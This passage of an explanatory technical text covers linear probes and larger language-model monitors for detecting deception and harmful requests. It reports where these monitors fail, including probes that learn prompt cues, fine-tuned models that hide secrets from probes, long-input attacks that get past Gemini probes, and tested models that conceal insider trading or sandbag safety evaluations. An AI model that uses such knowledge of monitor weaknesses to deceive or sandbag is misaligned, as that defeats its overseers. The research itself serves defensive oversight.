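| Tail forecast, other shapes | 0.4 to 17 | The same, but the steps may halve or double |

The counted bound is enough for a developer who could accept 3,000 harmful outputs per million. If even one would be unacceptable, the forecast is already a reason to delay. Between those limits, the decision depends on the shape of the tail, so the developer should try to test it. One quick check is to fit the tail to 100 of the prompts and see how well the fit predicts the worst of the other 900.

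A limited, monitored release is a stronger check. If 300,000 random prompts from real users produced no harmful outputs, the upper bound from counting would fall to 10 per million. If the steps doubled, those prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so finding none would be strong evidence against that tail. Finding none would hardly help distinguish between the other two tails, for which the expected numbers of harmful outputs are 0.4 and 0.1.

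## Linear probes beside larger monitors

A monitored release produces more conversations than people can read, and having an equally capable language model read them all could double the cost of running the system. A linear probe is a much cheaper monitor. While a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for a property such as deception. The language model has already calculated the activations, so the probe requires almost no extra computation.

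A probe is simple, but unlike a plain average, it has weights that must be fitted to labelled examples. Its score may therefore follow anything that happened to distinguish the two groups in those examples.

### Three ways to choose the weights

Let x be an activation vector and w the list of weights, so that the score is w·x = Σ wₖxₖ. Let μ₁ be the average activation vector for examples labelled deceptive and μ₀ the average for those labelled honest. The difference-of-means direction is

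w = μ₁ − μ₀.

It estimates how the activations of the two groups differ on average. A corrected version also uses S, the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within a group and how the numbers vary together:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

This is Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant from 1936. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, it is the direction that separates them best.

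Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers. The first is 1 higher on average in deceptive answers, and the second has the same average in both groups. Within each group, both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both rise when the text is formal. The difference of means gives weights of 1 and 0, so it ignores the second number. The corrected weights are proportional to 1 and −0.8, which removes much of the variation due to formality.

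Evaluators usually compare probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Here the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.76 and the corrected direction has 0.88, but the correction relies on the correlation. If the correlation falls to 0.4 in new data, the two directions do equally well. If it falls to zero, the corrected direction drops to 0.71 while the difference of means stays at 0.76.

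Logistic regression adds a constant b to the score w·x, turns the sum into a probability with the same logistic curve as an item response model, and chooses w and b to minimise the log loss. It doesn't assume normal distributions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, proves that with unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression finds the same direction as the corrected difference of means. But an activation vector of 8,192 numbers has about 34 million variances and covariances, which a real training set of a few hundred examples cannot determine. With so few examples, many directions separate the training set perfectly, so analysts usually add a penalty on large weights to choose among them.

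Marks and Tegmark use the corrected direction only on new examples from the same data set, and the plain difference of means on other data sets. On true and false statements, they found that the plain difference of means did worse than logistic regression in a model with 7 billion parameters and about as well in models with 13 and 70 billion. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the two methods on unfamiliar data for three behaviours. Logistic regression did better for deception (0.722 against 0.696) and for recognising high-stakes conversations (0.774 against 0.737), while the difference of means did better for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. The difference of means is therefore not generally a safer choice for detection.

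The difference-in-means direction has a clearer advantage over logistic regression when researchers add it to a model's activations to change the model's output. In one experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*, adding this direction moved a 13-billion-parameter model's treatment of false statements 77% of the way to its treatment of true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction.

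### Apollo's deception probes

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used logistic regression in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). For one of its training sets, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct processed each true statement twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be dishonest. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the rest could still end truthfully or falsely. Since both versions of a statement had the same words, the probe could only learn the effect of the instruction.

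Apollo tested its probes in different settings, where the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations or played characters with a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio report an AUROC of 0.964 for the role-playing test.

A monitor also needs a threshold. Apollo set one to flag 1% of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, and reported that the monitor caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. An AUROC would not reveal such a problem, because it measures only the order of the scores. It can also make a monitor sound better than it is. If the scores of deceptive and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC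 of 0.964 would catch only about 59% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Apollo considered probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence against deception. Later tests support that caution. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and tested whether probes could tell the characters' false answers from the model's usual correct ones. At first, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers then put both answers after the same character description.

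In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the answers the wrong way round.

| Training data for the probe | Original instructions | Same character | Formatting test |
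|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes seem to have partly learned whether an answer follows instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data for the last probe, their own, to break the link between truth and obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. The result for characters is more informative, because the training data contained none. But it depends on the study's definition of a lie, which includes any answer that contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when the model is openly playing someone else.

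Cooney and colleagues studied lying that comes from training rather than from a prompt. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that each model's written reasoning revealed it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. An Apollo-style probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities both fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, although it had an advantage because the models were chosen for reasoning that revealed the lie.

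A probe that transfers perfectly between topics may still not be detecting lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography, science or history had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two subjects. But every lie followed the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. A single general probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, and choosing the best probe in hindsight for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

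### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Giving probes better features might help if they fail because they pick up accidental ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a dictionary of thousands or more. Many latents appear to match recognisable concepts, so a probe that uses only a few relevant ones might need less data and transfer better.

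Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on sparse-autoencoder latents with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, across 113 classification tasks. For each task they chose the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data, first with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options and then without them. With plenty of balanced data, the sparse-autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. Including them gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, the probes also did worse on average than logistic regression, both with wrong labels and with unfamiliar data.

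The transfer can fail, as it did for one latent that responded to English words more than to the idea behind them. It detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on a French translation of the text.

The choice of baseline had a large effect. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, sparse-autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of data sets. This rose to 19.6% when only the sparse-autoencoder probes used every token, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes did too. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline or an unusual data set may explain an earlier report in favour of sparse autoencoders.

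In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts. Partly for that reason, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results concern classification, but defenders of sparse autoencoders mostly value them for exploring what a model represents. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that they may be useful for other tasks. An ordinary probe finds one direction for a property chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder can separate many features that nobody has labelled, and public tools already describe many latents. It is less clear whether the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered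 only 9% of them.

### Accuracy and cost on high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with larger monitors at detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other data sets. Their preferred probe uses a weighted average over tokens, with learned weights, instead of a plain average.

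The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. They did better than fine-tuned monitors with 1 billion parameters and about as well as medium-sized ones. The largest prompted monitors, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did better than the probes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block users automatically. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would run improved the probe considerably, and with more it did better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor.

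A plain linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate monitor of that size needs about 70 billion, or roughly 8 million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes take about a million times less computation than the monitors they tested.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A developer can combine the two by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets conversations below the lower threshold through, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger model. If the probe costs c per conversation, the larger model costs C, and the system refers a share r, the average cost is

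c + rC.

Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the probe sorts them like this:

| | Let through | Referred | Flagged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 5,500 | 4,000 |
| Harmless | 910,800 | 78,210 | 990 |

The larger model reads 83,710 conversations, so the system uses about 8.4% as much compute as having that model read all of them. Suppose the larger model catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The two stages together then catch 4,000 + 4,950 = 8,950 harmful conversations and raise 990 + 1,564 = 2,554 false alarms. The larger model alone would catch 9,000 and raise 19,800 false alarms.

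This optimistically assumes that the larger model does as well on doubtful cases as on the rest. If it catches only 85% of the harmful doubtful cases and flags 10% of the harmless ones, the totals are 8,675 catches and 8,811 false alarms. The saving also depends on a good probe. If scores for harmful and harmless conversations are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe that catches 43% at a 1% false-alarm rate would have to refer about 30% of all conversations to let through only 5% of the harmful ones.

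McKenzie and colleagues used a slightly different rule. They sent the cases closest to the median probe score to the larger model and averaged the two scores. In one comparison, referring 40% of cases matched the performance of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor that read everything. Even monitors weaker than the probe improved the combined results, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes. If only 1% are, as in the example above, the median conversation is harmless and the rule would refer the wrong cases. Referring cases that score between two set thresholds avoids this problem.

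The larger model, however good, can correct the probe's mistakes only on conversations the probe flags. Suppose half of the harmful conversations are of a new kind that the probe scores like harmless ones. The probe would then fail to flag 92% of those, or 4,600 a day.

### Probes in production

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this kind of problem at Google DeepMind, as they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and trained their probes mostly on short inputs. The table compares some of these probes with language models prompted to do the same job.

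| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

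Results on short inputs barely predicted the failures on long ones. Training on long inputs solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. Scoring short windows of text and using the highest score worked nearly as well without any long training examples. Taking a maximum carries a risk, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of scores. A simpler linear probe that used the highest running average missed few long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs.

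When the system referred 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. The configuration with the best balance of cost and accuracy had a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. These comparisons use a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so a developer using different weights might rank the monitors differently. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

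### What agreement and disagreement show

Suppose a probe and a larger monitor give different verdicts on 120 of 1,000 conversations. Even without labels, an evaluator knows that one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 12%, and at least one of them is wrong 6% of the time or more. If people then read the 120 conversations and side with the larger monitor on 75 and the probe on 45, the larger monitor is 3 percentage points more accurate on these 1,000. Errors on the other 880 don't affect this difference because both make them. For the same reason, McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same cases, uses only the cases on which they disagree.

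Disagreement between a probe and its labels can also help find labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probes classified many sentences as ungrammatical that were labelled grammatical in CoLA, a well-known test set. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. They first noticed the problem through a sparse-autoencoder latent, but plain logistic regression also identified it.

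Agreement is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on why the monitors make mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of conversations. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of conversations, and only 1.2% of those shared verdicts are wrong. If both learned the same mistakes from the same labels, they agree on every conversation, and 10% of the shared verdicts are wrong. Both would then score 100% on a test set with labels from the same source.

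The high-stakes study comes close to this situation. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training data for both the probes and the fine-tuned monitors, and labelled the test data. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. They checked some of the labels by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o, sometimes more than between two people. This human check, rather than the agreement between monitors, is the evidence that gross errors are unlikely. The prompted monitors were not trained on GPT-4o's labels, so their agreement with the probes is somewhat better evidence, although language models trained on similar text may still share mistakes.

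People therefore need to label a random sample of the cases on which the monitors agree, including those the probe lets through. In the example with a new kind of harmful conversation, about one in 190 of the conversations let through would be harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five harmful ones. Without the new kind, the expected number would be about 0.5.
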